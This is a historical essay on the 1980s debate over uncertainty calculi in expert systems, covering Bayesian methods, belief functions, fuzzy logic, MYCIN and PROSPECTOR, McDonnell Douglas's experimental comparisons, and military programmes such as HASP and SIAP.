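Cheeseman defended conditional independence in a similar way. Rauch had treated it as one assumption among others, but Cheeseman called it the only consistent assumption when one knows nothing about how the reports interact. It is a special case of choosing the distribution with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. In their chapter of the 1986 book, Raj Bhatnagar and Kanal listed three objections that Wise and Henrion had raised: the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities, it can depend on the order in which one applies the known facts, and nobody had explained why entropy was the right quantity to maximize.

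Cheeseman's best argument was that a definite prediction can reveal what a model is missing. For the two reports from one aircraft, independence predicts that 4 percent of merchant ships will produce both. The true figure in that example was 8 percent, because the crew sometimes watched the wrong ship. If the program kept records, its engineers could see the difference and look for the cause. Until those records are collected, though, the program will keep giving a probability of 0.75 when the correct value is 0.6.

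In one sense, even an officer with no usable prior must have one. Suppose the officer would keep the helicopter on board after report A alone and send it after both reports. With a threshold of one half, the first choice makes sense only if the prior probability of a warship is at most 0.2, and the second only if it is at least 0.08, so the officer is acting as if the prior lay in that range. An officer whose choices fit no prior is making a demonstrable mistake. But the choices give only a range, and the theory does not determine which number in it is right. Lindley's proofs show that beliefs should be consistent, but a navy also needs them to be accurate, which requires knowledge of the traffic.

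### Knowing how little one knows

A probability of 0.5 may come from long observation or from complete ignorance, and critics complained that a single number does not show which. Cheeseman considered a box that puts out a string of decimal digits. Before seeing any digits, one gives a probability of 0.1 that the next is a 7. After seeing 10,000 digits, with 1,000 of each kind, one still gives 0.1, but further evidence could now move the estimate much less. A standard deviation, now about 0.003, can express this change. The standard deviation matters when one can gather more evidence before deciding, but not when the decision must be made immediately.

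Lindley called the general technique "extending the conversation", which meant adding variables until the model contained whatever the critic thought was missing. The network for the patrol aircraft already does this. Its probability of a warship is 0.6, but a radio check would move it to 0.93 or to 0.2. The officer can see from that spread how unsettled the 0.6 is, so the network doesn't need a second kind of number to show it.

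Saffiotti thought such answers pleased philosophers more than program designers, because they moved the difficulty from representation to computation. Lemmer, who generally favored neither side, agreed in 1988 that belief functions had much better developed ways of expressing "certainty about certainty". He compared the Bayesians' claim that they could do the same in principle to the claim that a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, can do anything a real computer can.

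But Lemmer also complained that critics counted the numbers Bayesian methods required and seldom counted those for belief functions. For ten mutually exclusive possibilities, a probability distribution takes 10 numbers and a full belief function takes 1,024. For ten yes-or-no events that can occur together, a distribution takes 1,024 and a belief function takes 2¹⁰²⁴, which is more than 10³⁰⁸. No expert would supply either set directly. Bayesians had well-understood assumptions for filling in the rest from a few judgments, but Lemmer knew of no general technique for eliciting belief functions. This seems a fair answer to the complaint that probability needs more data than its rivals.

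### Whether vagueness is a kind of chance

Zadeh's objection differed from the others because it concerned what a statement means, not how much evidence supports it. Zadeh (1985), in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, asked how to represent "it is very likely that Mary is young" and how to infer from it the likelihood that Mary is not very young. Neither "young" nor "very likely" has a sharp boundary. Zadeh argued that fuzzy logic could handle such sentences and conventional probability could not.

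Cheeseman (1985), in *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, replied that fuzzy methods used the same representation as the corresponding probabilistic methods, and that the probabilistic methods assumed less where the calculations differed. He argued that a vague category has a typical member, and that an object belongs to the category to the degree that its features would be likely in a member.

Jim Baldwin of Bristol University proposed a similar link between probability and fuzzy membership in the 1988 replies. One asks a group of people whether a term applies, and the proportion who say yes is the degree of membership. If 70 of 100 officers would call a contact at 22 knots "fast", it is fast to degree 0.7. But if 60 of the 100 would call it "close", anywhere from 30 to 60 could call it both, so the same objection applies to these memberships as to RUM's certainties.

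The probabilistic reading is also more useful for identifying ships. Suppose observers call a contact "fast" 70 percent of the time when it is moving at 22 knots and 5 percent of the time when it is moving at 12. A report of "fast" is then 14 times as likely at 22 knots as at 12, and the program can use it to update the probabilities of the ship types, as it would any other report, without the officer having to decide whether the contact really is fast.

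In one of Zadeh's better examples, the distance from A to B is approximately *a*, the distance from B to C is approximately *b*, and the problem is to find the distance from A to C. If a buoy is about 10 miles from one ship and about 4 miles from another, the ships are roughly 6 to 14 miles apart. Fuzzy logic gives that range directly, with blurred ends. Zadeh admitted that a Bayesian could treat the two distances as probability distributions but called the analysis complex and unnatural. The Bayesian would also need a distribution for the angle between the two lines, which the problem doesn't provide. By 1988 Zadeh's claim was milder than in 1985. He now held that the techniques suited different problems, so it made no sense to rank them from best to worst. Zadeh (2002), in *Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic*, still called the two complementary.

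### Shafer and the design of an argument

Shafer did not think that belief functions should replace probability everywhere. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Shafer (1987) argued that belief functions were of interest because most applications lack some of the inputs a Bayesian analysis needs. He also argued that, under either theory, a set of if-then rules does not contain enough structure for any argument about probability. Somebody has to design the argument by deciding how to divide the evidence, judging each part and choosing how to combine the parts.

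The patrol aircraft example shows how the choice of design changes the result. Suppose the crew is watching the right ship with probability 0.8. If it is, the radar report establishes "warship" with probability 0.6 and the position report with probability 0.5. Separately, the reports give supports of 0.48 and 0.40, which Dempster's rule combines into 0.69, but this counts the crew's reliability twice. A better design first combines the two reports on the assumption that the crew has the right ship, which gives 0.8, and then multiplies by 0.8 for the crew's reliability, which gives 0.64. Separate rules for each report, each with its own number, cannot represent the judgment that both reports depend on the same crew.

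In 1984 Shafer submitted a paper on sorting dependent evidence in this way to the main American conference on artificial intelligence, which rejected it. He writes in his memoir, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, that he was not surprised, because the paper hardly resembled a computer science paper.

Statisticians objected that probability theory at least defines independence, while Shafer offered only intuition. Shafer answered that people must still judge when the definition applies, and that even Bayes' rule depends on a judgment about how the information arrived. Suppose the aircraft crew always reports a warship outside the merchant lanes but reports only half of the merchant ships it sees there. A report of "outside the lanes" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 to 0.1, or 6, instead of the 3 in the table. A Bayesian can add the crew's reporting habits to the model, but must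 think to do so, because the formula gives no sign that they are missing.

Dempster's rule remains harder to apply, because it is less clear what one is judging. In one of Lemmer's examples, two sensors, such as a radar and an infrared detector, operate independently and seldom make mistakes. Lemmer found that one should not use the rule to combine their reports when drawing conclusions about a population, because the sensors' accuracy makes the reports depend on each other.

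Shafer's point about rules has held up well. It is also compatible with Pearl's work, since a belief network is one way of recording a design. Shafer and Prakash Shenoy showed in 1986 that a similar scheme of local calculations works for belief functions and includes Pearl's as a special case.

### Paul Cohen's endorsements

Cohen thought the numbers themselves were the problem. An expert who says 0.6 has already combined several reasons into one number, and a program that receives only that number cannot recover them. Saffiotti illustrated the problem with a friend who sold schoolbooks. The friend was honest about 80 percent of the time but lied about his schoolbooks, so 0.8 was the wrong weight for nearly anything he said.

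Cohen proposed attaching to each statement a list of reasons for believing or doubting it, which he called endorsements. He compared them to the stamps and notes officials add to a document as it passes through an office. His program SOLOMON attached them to rules, data, tasks and conclusions. A rule that contacts outside the merchant lanes are not merchant ships might carry three endorsements: the link is a correlation with no known cause, the rule is a default for use when nothing better is available, and an error would be dangerous. An officer could read these, and a program could use them to decide what to check next.

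The difficulty came when several rules led to the same conclusion. SOLOMON only accumulated the endorsements, and nobody had a convincing method for ranking two conclusions with different lists of endorsements. A later program for recognizing plans had rules for combining particular endorsements, and Cohen began to accept numbers again. In 1988 he agreed that the work on combining endorsements had had little success.

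Cheeseman considered endorsements a new name for keeping track of the evidence behind each conditional probability, which probability theory already required. He also pointed out that a system without numbers may establish that "warship" is the most plausible of ten types, but not whether it is probable. Spiegelhalter added that a number stored with its source was as explicit as anybody could wish.

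The Bayesian way to handle the friend who sells schoolbooks is to use the probability that he is truthful given the subject of the conversation. Saffiotti found this elegant but asked where all those conditional probabilities would come from. The worry is reasonable, although whoever writes endorsements also has to know that the friend lies about schoolbooks, and finding that out is most of the work.

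By then Cohen had moved on to a broader complaint, that researchers were refining ways to update beliefs, mostly in diagnosis, and neglecting what a program should do when it is uncertain. About half of the roughly 50 papers at the third workshop, in 1987, mentioned no application. He preferred programs such as Hearsay-II, which recognized speech by choosing carefully what to work on next, and called the choice of calculus a detail. His criticism was largely fair to the literature but less fair to decision analysis, where analysts can use an influence diagram to calculate the value of each possible check. A program also cannot tell whether a check is worth making without some estimate of what it is likely to find.

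### Lindley's challenge and Spiegelhalter's reply

Lindley tried to show, using examples from fuzzy logic and belief functions, that probability did better. In *The philosophy of statistics*, Lindley (2000) still held that uncertainties can be combined only by the rules of probability.

Whether anybody met Lindley's challenge depends on what "better" means. If it means more accurate conclusions from the same information, none of the critics' arguments produced a clear case against Lindley, and settling the question took experiments such as those at McDonnell Douglas. If it includes the effort of building the model and the time to run it, the rival methods had some successes. Fuzzy logic handled Zadeh's distances with less work, and RUM's formulas ran fast enough for a cockpit. Other critics wanted things that accuracy does not measure. Bonissone listed 13 requirements for a method, including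 that it should record the reasons for and against each hypothesis and distinguish conflict from ignorance. Chandrasekaran and Tanner (1985), in *Uncertainty Handling in Expert Systems*, doubted that handling uncertainty was a single activity and wanted a different method for each type of problem.

The dispute never ended in agreement. *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*, a non-probabilist's report on the 1993 conference, observed that supporters of probability believed everybody had now accepted it, that others disagreed, and that the two groups got along.

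Spiegelhalter made a smaller claim than Lindley and supported it with working systems. *Probabilistic Expert Systems in Medicine* (Spiegelhalter, 1987) drew on three projects then under way to argue that a consistent probabilistic approach, carefully applied, could meet many of the practical demands that had led builders to reject probability. In 1988 he accepted that probability does not suit everything people call uncertainty. His main argument for using probability in expert systems was that such a system handles many similar cases, so its builders can check and correct its numbers.

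For example, in the table for the ship contact, a warship has a 0.8 probability of producing report A. Suppose the engineers trust this figure about as much as if they had watched ten warships and seen eight emit the signal. The patrol then meets 20 more warships, and 10 emit it. The revised probability is 18 out of 30, or 0.6, and the report's likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 3. The engineers can thus correct the table with the same rules they use to identify a contact. Spiegelhalter claimed that no other method could do this systematically as cases accumulate. An engineer could adjust a certainty factor or one of RUM's strengths after a mistake, as General Electric's group did with LOTTA, but had no rule for how much to change it.

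Hospitals see many patients and usually learn what was wrong with them. A navy can collect similar records on peacetime traffic, because most ships are eventually identified, but it has far fewer records of ships whose captains are trying to hide.

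## McDonnell Douglas's tests of the rival methods

Between 1986 and 1989, a group at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas in St. Louis tested the main formal methods for reasoning under uncertainty on simulated cases, under the company's own research and development program. Engineers can test a method this way without records of real cases, because they know the right answer to a problem they made up.

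Many builders thought the choice of method hardly mattered, in which case they could use the simplest one and ignore the theoretical dispute. Doyle's *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction* (1983) referred to experiments in which expert systems had proved insensitive to their numbers. Heckerman recalled that at each of the first three workshops on uncertainty, at least one researcher argued that the inference method made no significant difference in large systems. Wise and Henrion looked for experiments testing this belief and found none.

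### Minimum cross-entropy

Each test needed a correct answer to compare the methods' results with. A problem with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion, each true or false, has eight possible combinations. If the probabilities of all eight are known and the user is certain about the evidence, the correct answer can be found by counting, as with the ship contact.

Counting is not enough when the user is only 66 percent sure of the radar emission, since many sets of eight probabilities agree with that statement. Minimum cross-entropy selects the set that departs least from the original one, measured by:

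sum over all combinations of new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

For one uncertain piece of evidence, this method gives the same weighted average that PROSPECTOR used. With two, a program adjusts the eight numbers to fit the first piece and then the second. The second adjustment usually disturbs the fit to the first, so the program repeats both until the numbers stop changing. Suppose the contact is certainly outside the merchant lanes and the operator is 66 percent sure of the emission. Among contacts outside the lanes, the probability of a warship is 0.75 with the emission and 0.158 without it, so the probability that this contact is a warship is 0.66 × 0.75 + 0.34 × 0.158 = 0.55.

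Wise and Henrion, then at Carnegie Mellon University, and the McDonnell Douglas group arrived at this standard independently. Its main support is a 1980 proof by Shore and Johnson that no other updating method satisfies four consistency requirements, one of which is that restating the information in an equivalent form should not change the answer.

Critics could object that the yardstick assumes probability is right. Henrion (1986), in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, had called the criticisms of probability in expert systems largely misplaced, so at least one of the yardstick's designers was not neutral. The objection has little force when the evidence is certain, because the yardstick is then only a count of cases, but it is stronger when the evidence is uncertain. In the ship example, PROSPECTOR's method gives 0.62, an error of 0.07 by the yardstick. But Bayes'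 rule also gives 0.62 if the operator's 66 percent is a judgment made before anyone considered the ship's position. The position report makes a warship likelier, which then raises the probability of the emission from 0.66 to 0.78. Minimum cross-entropy instead keeps it at 0.66, treating that figure as the operator's final probability.

Both readings are defensible. Wise (1986) conceded in *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* that there was no formally correct Bayesian way to handle uncertain evidence directly, and defended minimum cross-entropy as the nearest thing to one. The two readings agree whenever the pieces of evidence are independent over all cases, as they were in about half the networks in the company's first study.

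### PROSPECTOR on random networks

For that study, Yadrick and colleagues randomly generated 800 small networks, 400 in which the two pieces of evidence were independent and 400 in which they were associated. They kept only those in which the probability of the conclusion given one piece of evidence lay between its probabilities given neither and given both. This removed networks in which, for example, either piece alone supported the conclusion but the two together counted against it. PROSPECTOR's error on such networks often exceeded 0.5, so the group considered them outside the method's scope and excluded them to be fair to it.

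That left 66 independent and 73 associated networks. The group gave each piece of evidence the probabilities 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 in turn, which made 25 cases per network and 3,475 in all. It took PROSPECTOR's parameters directly from the known probabilities, so human misjudgment did not affect the results.

| | Independent evidence | Associated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 66 | 73 |
| Average error | 0.014 | 0.022 |
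| Largest error in a network, on average | 0.055 | 0.083 |
| Networks where multiplying likelihood ratios worked best | 61 | 58 |

PROSPECTOR's AND rule was the most accurate in 14 networks and its OR rule in 6. The AND rule works well only if the conclusion is about as probable with either piece of evidence alone as with neither, and small departures from this made multiplication more accurate. A builder who wrote an AND rule just because an expert said "and" would therefore often have lost accuracy.

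PROSPECTOR's average errors were small, but they grew with the strength of the evidence, which the group measured as the difference between the conclusion's probability given both pieces of evidence and its probability given neither.

The group illustrated this with a case in which the conclusion and the evidence are all rare, as in some of PROSPECTOR's real mineral networks. The conclusion has a prior probability of 0.05, and the two independent pieces of evidence have priors of 0.01 and 0.02. The first piece alone raises the conclusion to 0.60, the second to 0.70, and both together to 0.95. These numbers fix all eight probabilities, so one can work out both the correct answer and PROSPECTOR's:

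| User's probability for each piece | Correct answer | PROSPECTOR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

PROSPECTOR does tolerably when the user is certain but badly when the user is not. With two half-believed pieces of evidence, it reports 0.84 instead of 0.57, because it assumes conditional independence, whereas the evidence here is independent over all cases. Under PROSPECTOR's assumption, the two pieces would occur together in 3.4 percent of the cases where the conclusion is true, but they actually do so in 0.4 percent. PROSPECTOR therefore greatly overstates how much two doubtful indications corroborate each other.

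The group tested PROSPECTOR's method on networks that broke its main assumption, which is a fair objection to the test. But a builder working from an expert's estimates would seldom know which kind of independence held, if either did. The case also resembles many military problems, where submarines and hostile ships are rare and reports are often doubtful.

Because errors varied within each network, Yadrick and colleagues also warned that a system's accuracy depends on the answers its users give. Builders therefore cannot predict that accuracy without knowing roughly how the answers will be distributed. A system adjusted on cases where a certain piece of evidence was usually present could do poorly where that evidence was usually absent.

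### Larger rule sets

Yadrick and colleagues acknowledged that a system with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion is very small. They said they had stopped there because errors in a large network can compound or cancel, and an experimenter could deliberately build one with large or small errors.

Wise went somewhat further, testing six methods on 36 rule sets of one to twelve rules. The sets varied in depth, the number of conditions per rule and whether rules shared evidence. Wise scored the methods on a scale where 1 was a perfect match with minimum cross-entropy, 0 was no better than random guessing and −1 was the worst possible answer. Ordinary probability with conditional independence was the most robust method, with a worst score of 0.64 on any rule set, compared with 0.52 for MYCIN. Three of the others did no better than random guessing on some sets.

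The sixth method was a version of MYCIN that Wise had repaired to respond to conditions known to be false, which the original ignores. The worst score fell from 0.52 to 0.01. The repaired version still took the smallest certainty factor for AND, so it used only one piece of evidence. When the evidence was mixed, it reacted strongly to that piece, while the original stayed near the prior and made smaller errors, so repairing such formulas one at a time can make some results worse.

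Wise also showed that the AND formula can miss strong evidence. Suppose a rule needs three conditions. One was 95 percent probable from the start and no reports have come in about it, so its certainty factor is 0. The other two were improbable at first, but reports have now established both. The probability that all three hold is now about 0.95, but MYCIN takes the smallest factor, 0, and leaves the combination at its original, very low probability. When Wise reanalyzed figures that MYCIN's developers had published, MYCIN's response to evidence was only about half of what it should have been. According to Henrion and colleagues, it moved in the wrong direction in a quarter of the cases.

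Wise and Henrion had tried a more realistic problem, diagnosing nuclear reactor accidents. It had 18 propositions and nine published rules, to which they added two about how often accidents occur. They entered the rules before the facts of a case, because new facts can overturn a rule. For example, a rule that a swollen belly and morning sickness mean a 40 percent chance of pregnancy no longer holds once the doctor learns that the patient is male.

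In four test cases, fuzzy logic gave answers that were too extreme, and MYCIN did the same to a lesser degree. Belief functions always did slightly worse than chance. Wise and Henrion blamed a flaw in the theory. Under the theory, a source that is reliable 80 percent of the time gives its claim a support of 0.8. But if there is even a tiny chance that the source is wrong when it is reliable, the support drops to 0, because its report no longer strictly rules anything out. No sensor is infallible, so a program that followed this reasoning would disregard reports of incoming missiles.

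An analyst can avoid this problem by defining "reliable" to include that nothing else went wrong, which might lower the support from 0.8 to 0.799. The poor score therefore reflects how Wise and Henrion set up the belief functions more than what the theory requires. They called their results illustrative and suggested that belief functions deserved a fairer test.

### Giving every method its best numbers

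In the early tests, each method's parameters came from its published definition. For MYCIN this meant the 1975 definition of a certainty factor, which does not fit MYCIN's own combining formula. Working engineers paid little attention to such definitions and adjusted the numbers until the system gave sensible answers.

Wise, Perrin and colleagues (1987), in *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*, allowed for this. For each of 109 random networks of the same small size, a computer searched for the parameters that brought each method as close as possible to minimum cross-entropy over 25 combinations of evidence. The result was the best that any amount of adjustment could achieve. As a baseline, the group added a plain linear equation, which it expected to do worst:

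P(conclusion) = a + b₁ × P(first piece) + b₂ × P(second piece)

The fourth method, an "independence model", stores the probability of the conclusion for each of the four combinations of two pieces of evidence, and weights each by the product of the user's probabilities for the two pieces.

| Method | Parameters | Average error | Largest error on any network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equation | 3 | 0.048 | 0.152 |
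| MYCIN | 5 | 0.048 | 0.156 |
| PROSPECTOR | 7 | 0.047 | 0.148 |
| Independence model | 4 | 0.006 | 0.036 |

These are root mean squared errors, so they aren't directly comparable with the 1986 averages. MYCIN and PROSPECTOR were no better than the linear equation, and they did well and badly on almost the same networks. The correlation between PROSPECTOR's errors and the linear equation's was 0.99.

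The explanation lies in a condition called additivity:

P(C | both) = P(C | first only) + P(C | second only) − P(C | neither)

The linear equation is accurate only when the evidence is additive, meaning that the second piece of evidence raises the probability by the same amount whether or not the first is present. The group found that the errors of all three methods were close to 0.12 times the departure from additivity. MYCIN and PROSPECTOR have extra parameters but performed as if they had only three. The independence model has a fourth, so it can represent pieces of evidence that mean little separately but a great deal together.

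The ship contact suggests that the tie is less general than it looks. The probability of a warship is 0.03 with neither report, 0.33 with the emission alone, 0.16 with the position alone and 0.75 with both. If the effects of the two reports were additive, the probability with both would be 0.46, so the linear equation cannot fit this case. PROSPECTOR fits all four values exactly because it multiplies odds instead of adding probabilities. The two methods give similar results in the middle of the probability scale and diverge near 0 and 1.

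Wise and colleagues sampled evenly over all possible sets of eight probabilities. This puts the conclusion's prior probability between 0.3 and 0.7 about three quarters of the time, so most of the 109 networks probably fell in that range. A prior as low as the 0.05 in the earlier mineral case would occur about once in 5,000 networks. The tie is therefore good evidence about conclusions that are roughly as likely as not, but weak evidence about rare ones.

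The independence model also won partly because the problem was small. When the evidence is certain, the model looks up the right answer, so it cannot be wrong. But the number of stored probabilities doubles with each added piece of evidence. The group suggested leaving out probabilities that made little difference. It acknowledged that it had assumed its results would carry over to larger networks, and that adding AND and OR rules might have helped MYCIN and PROSPECTOR.

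### Sixty employees and a faulty machine

Supporters of the MYCIN and PROSPECTOR methods also argued that people found them natural. A slightly inaccurate formula might still produce a better system if experts could express what they knew in it. Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (1989), in *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, tested this with 60 volunteers from the company, ranging from experienced knowledge engineers to newcomers.

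First, every volunteer learned to diagnose an imaginary machine. A screen showed a temperature and a pressure, the volunteer typed whether the machine was working or malfunctioning, and the program then showed the right answer. Training continued until the volunteer got about 85 percent right over 20 trials in a row, which was close to the best possible. The machine malfunctioned in 90 percent of cases when both readings were high, 20 percent when only one was, and 10 percent when neither was, but the volunteers did not see these figures.

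The group then assigned ten volunteers at random to each of six methods. Each volunteer read instructions, built a small expert system, tried it on readings they chose and adjusted it until satisfied. Finally, each system diagnosed 30 new cases.

| Method | Correct when readings agreed | Correct when readings conflicted | Strength given to high pressure alone | Strength given to high temperature alone |
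|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 90% | 31% | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| PROSPECTOR | 85% | 26% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Independence model | 87% | 74% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Linear equation | 85% | 53% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Fuzzy logic | 84% | 57% | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Belief functions | 93% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All six methods did well when both readings were normal or both were high. When one was high and the other normal, a system that always answered "working" would have been right about 80 percent of the time. The EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR systems were right much less than half the time, so they must have reported a malfunction in most of these cases. The volunteers who built them had been no more likely than the others to make that mistake during training, so they knew the right answer but failed to build it into their systems.

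The last two columns suggest why. After the group converted each method's numbers to a scale from 0 to 1, they showed that the EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR users had given a single high reading far too much weight. The comparison is rough, since a certainty factor and a proportion mean different things. The true figure was 0.2. Users of the other methods also overestimated it, but they mostly stayed at or below 0.5, so their systems could still answer "working".

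PROSPECTOR's formula gives the right diagnosis every time when its strengths are calculated from the true frequencies, so it was not the source of the errors. With those strengths, it puts the probability of a malfunction at 0.88 when both readings are high, 0.32 when one is and 0.03 when neither is. Vaughan and colleagues reported that at least one volunteer using each method built a very accurate system. They suspected that users of EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR could not adjust their numbers for the conflicting cases without making their systems less accurate on the common ones. Systems with explicit rules for conflicting readings were generally less accurate than those that left these cases to default values.

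The objection to the yardstick largely does not apply to this experiment, because a diagnosis was right if it matched the state of the simulated machine. The design did favor the independence model in another way. Users of that model are asked how often the machine fails when neither reading is high, when each is high alone, and when both are high, and the experimenters generated the cases from the same four numbers. A problem with many interacting symptoms would not allow such convenient questions. The groups were also small. The statistically clear finding is that the EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR systems did worse on conflicting readings than any system did on agreeing ones. The ranking of the other four systems is much less certain.

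Volunteers who learn about a machine in one session may also store their knowledge differently from an officer with twenty years at sea. Vaughan and colleagues raised this limitation, and noted that experts in complex fields might be able to state only simple rules. Rule-based methods could then lose their disadvantage.

### Tests with real experts

Two studies from the same years used real experts. NASA's Ames center partly funded one of them, Heckerman's study of Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. The team first built Pathfinder with a method inspired by belief functions, then switched it to Bayes' rule without telling the pathologist who had supplied its knowledge. After a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

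For the formal comparison in 1988, a junior pathologist examined 26 old cases under a microscope and recorded the features. Heckerman dropped two cases because the lists of features confused the expert and two of the methods could not handle them. Three methods then used the same probabilities to calculate beliefs over 51 diseases. The expert rated each answer from 0 to 10 for how well it matched his own beliefs, without knowing which method had produced it.

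| Method | Expert's rating | Added risk from wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with conditional independence | 8.52 | 831 |
| Odds, as in PROSPECTOR | 7.33 | 831 |
| Simplified belief functions | 0.03 | 10,587 |

The last column measures harm in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. The expert had judged how bad each wrong diagnosis would be for a patient with each disease, since mistaking a cancer for a passing infection is far worse than the reverse. By this measure, using the belief-function method instead of Bayes' rule was as bad as an extra 1 percent risk of death.

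Heckerman used the expert's judgment as the standard because a standard derived from one method's principles would have favored that method. In the Dempster-Shafer method, the team had given each disease its own frame of discernment, so evidence against a disease could never lower its score. Heckerman described the method as a warning of what novices can produce from a confusing literature, and did not present its poor result as a verdict on Dempster-Shafer theory.

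The gap between Bayes' rule and odds is more informative, because both methods are forms of probability. It reflects the odds method's trouble with more than two mutually exclusive hypotheses. Suppose a contact is equally likely to be a warship, a trawler or a tanker, and ten reports arrive, each with a probability of 0.8 if it is a warship, 0.6 if it is a trawler and 0.2 if it is a tanker. Bayes' rule makes a warship 95 percent probable. The odds method compares each type separately with the other two combined. The reports raise the odds of both a warship and a trawler, so the warship gets only 57 percent once the three probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100 percent.

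The expert still preferred the odds method in 5 of the 24 cases. Heckerman's explanation was that some features in Pathfinder were not independent, so Bayes' rule gave them too much weight, and the blunter odds method partly offset the error. The statistical evidence for the expert's overall preference for Bayes' rule was modest, and the two methods led to equally good decisions. PROSPECTOR's method and a belief network had also tied on the Navy's ship images. Choosing among reasonable probabilistic methods seems to have mattered much less than avoiding a bad one.

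Henrion and Cooley (1987), in *An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering for Expert Systems*, compared whole methods of building a system rather than formulas. They built two systems to diagnose and treat root disorders in apple trees, one with if-then rules and one with an influence diagram. Henrion and colleagues later reported that the rule-based system recommended a fungicide whenever it suspected a fungal infection, while the influence diagram weighed the probability of infection against the cost of treatment and the value of a healthy tree. The influence diagram took somewhat more effort to build but covered more situations.

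The two approaches also treated the expert differently. The builders of the rule-based system adjusted its rules until it agreed with the expert as closely as possible. In one case, the analysis with the influence diagram showed that the fungicide was barely worth its cost, which went against the expert's intuition. The analyst asked him to consider whether the calculation might be right. He went through it, learned something about the problem and changed his mind. A test that scores a program by its agreement with an expert, as Heckerman's ratings did, would have counted that useful disagreement as an error.

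Vaughan and colleagues thought that studies with a single expert could not show which method was easier to use, because the expert's preferences, the software and the builders' skills all varied along with the method. This is a fair criticism of the orchard study, since different people could have produced a different result. A later experiment avoided part of the problem by measuring the time needed to find a fault. In *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, Kalagnanam and Henrion compared expert mechanics' rules for finding faults in motorcycle engines with a strategy calculated from the mechanics' own estimates. The strategy was to test next whichever part had the lowest ratio of testing time to probability of failure. It reduced the expected time to find a fault by an average of 14 percent, and it remained faster when the estimates were inaccurate.

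## What the military and aerospace programmes built and how it performed

McDonnell Douglas's experiments tested the uncertainty calculus separately from the rest of an expert system. A program for a sonar station or a cockpit also needed usable data, enough speed to keep up with events, and people to keep its rules current. The programmes that DARPA, the armed forces and NASA paid for are the best evidence of how much the calculus mattered compared with these other needs.

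### HASP and SIAP

HASP, the ocean surveillance program, produced the earliest test results. Over their first year, Nii and colleagues learned that they could not list every possible explanation of the sounds and eliminate the bad ones, the method Stanford's chemistry program DENDRAL used for molecules. They then adopted the "blackboard" design of the speech program Hearsay-II, in which many small groups of rules read and revise a shared account of the situation.

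HASP built its account in levels, with rules that joined segments of sound into lines on the sonogram, lines into harmonic sets, harmonic sets into sources such as a propeller or shaft, and sources into vessels. Rules also worked downward from a suspected vessel to the sounds it should make. In a published example, the ratio between the frequencies of two sources fitted the shaft and propeller of a vessel class code-named Cherry, so the program assigned both sources to one vessel. It also listed another property the propeller's sound should have if the vessel was a Cherry.

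HASP represented uncertainty with informal weights that rules raised or lowered. One rule, for example, added 0.3 to two classes if a source's harmonics had been stable for a while. The vessel in the example ended up with weights of 8.4 for Cherry, 6.9 for Iris, 6.2 for Tulip and 4.8 for Poppy. An analyst could use these numbers to rank the classes, but not to tell whether Cherry was probable. Dividing each weight by the total would give Cherry 32 percent, but nothing in the method justifies that step. The program also treated repeated low-weight conjectures as a sign that the analysis had bogged down.

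The HASP phase ended in the fall of 1975, and the same company continued the work as SIAP from 1976. Between December 1976 and March 1978, the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the government on technology, ran three experiments comparing the system with two expert sonar analysts.

| What MITRE tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting and classifying vessels from data derived from real ocean events | Comparable to an expert analyst on a restricted scene |
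| Combining data from several arrays, over three hours | As good as one analyst and better than the other |
| Extracting features from the signal automatically | A similar description of the scene, but significantly more contacts than the analysts found |

These are good results for the 1970s, and better evidence than most later military programs could offer. By Nii and colleagues' account, though, the experiments compared the program with the analysts rather than with a record of which ships were present, so they could not reveal mistakes that the program and the analysts shared. Nii and colleagues joked that the program had outstripped their own experts, but MITRE's findings support a more modest claim.

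The extra contacts in the third experiment came from the input data. HASP had never processed real signals, because people had picked out the line segments and described them. SIAP had to automate that step, and its sponsor required it to use signal-processing software that another contractor had written for a different purpose. The software smoothed out many of the clues HASP had relied on, and it tended to split one wide line into several narrow ones, which looked like additional sources. The weights had not caused the problem, and the team left them alone. It added rules that regrouped the lines using the program's existing hypotheses about the ships, and the extra contacts nearly disappeared.

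SIAP worked on all the vessels at once, but analysts wanted explanations that covered one vessel at a time and included only the important steps. The team had to write another set of rules to select and order the events worth reporting.

SIAP ended in early 1980 after a demonstration on real ocean data in real time. Its builders estimated that it needed 100 to 1,000 times less computing than conventional methods. They designed its successors to work alongside an analyst, who could resolve ambiguities that the software could not.

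### Strategic Computing

DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, partly in response to Japan's "fifth generation" computer project. It aimed to build a machine that could see, hear, speak and reason. The Los Angeles Times (1985) described it as a five-year, $600 million effort, and the Defense Department had spent about $1 billion by the time the programme ended in 1993. War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, traces the programme to DARPA's view that a lack of computing power was holding back artificial intelligence.

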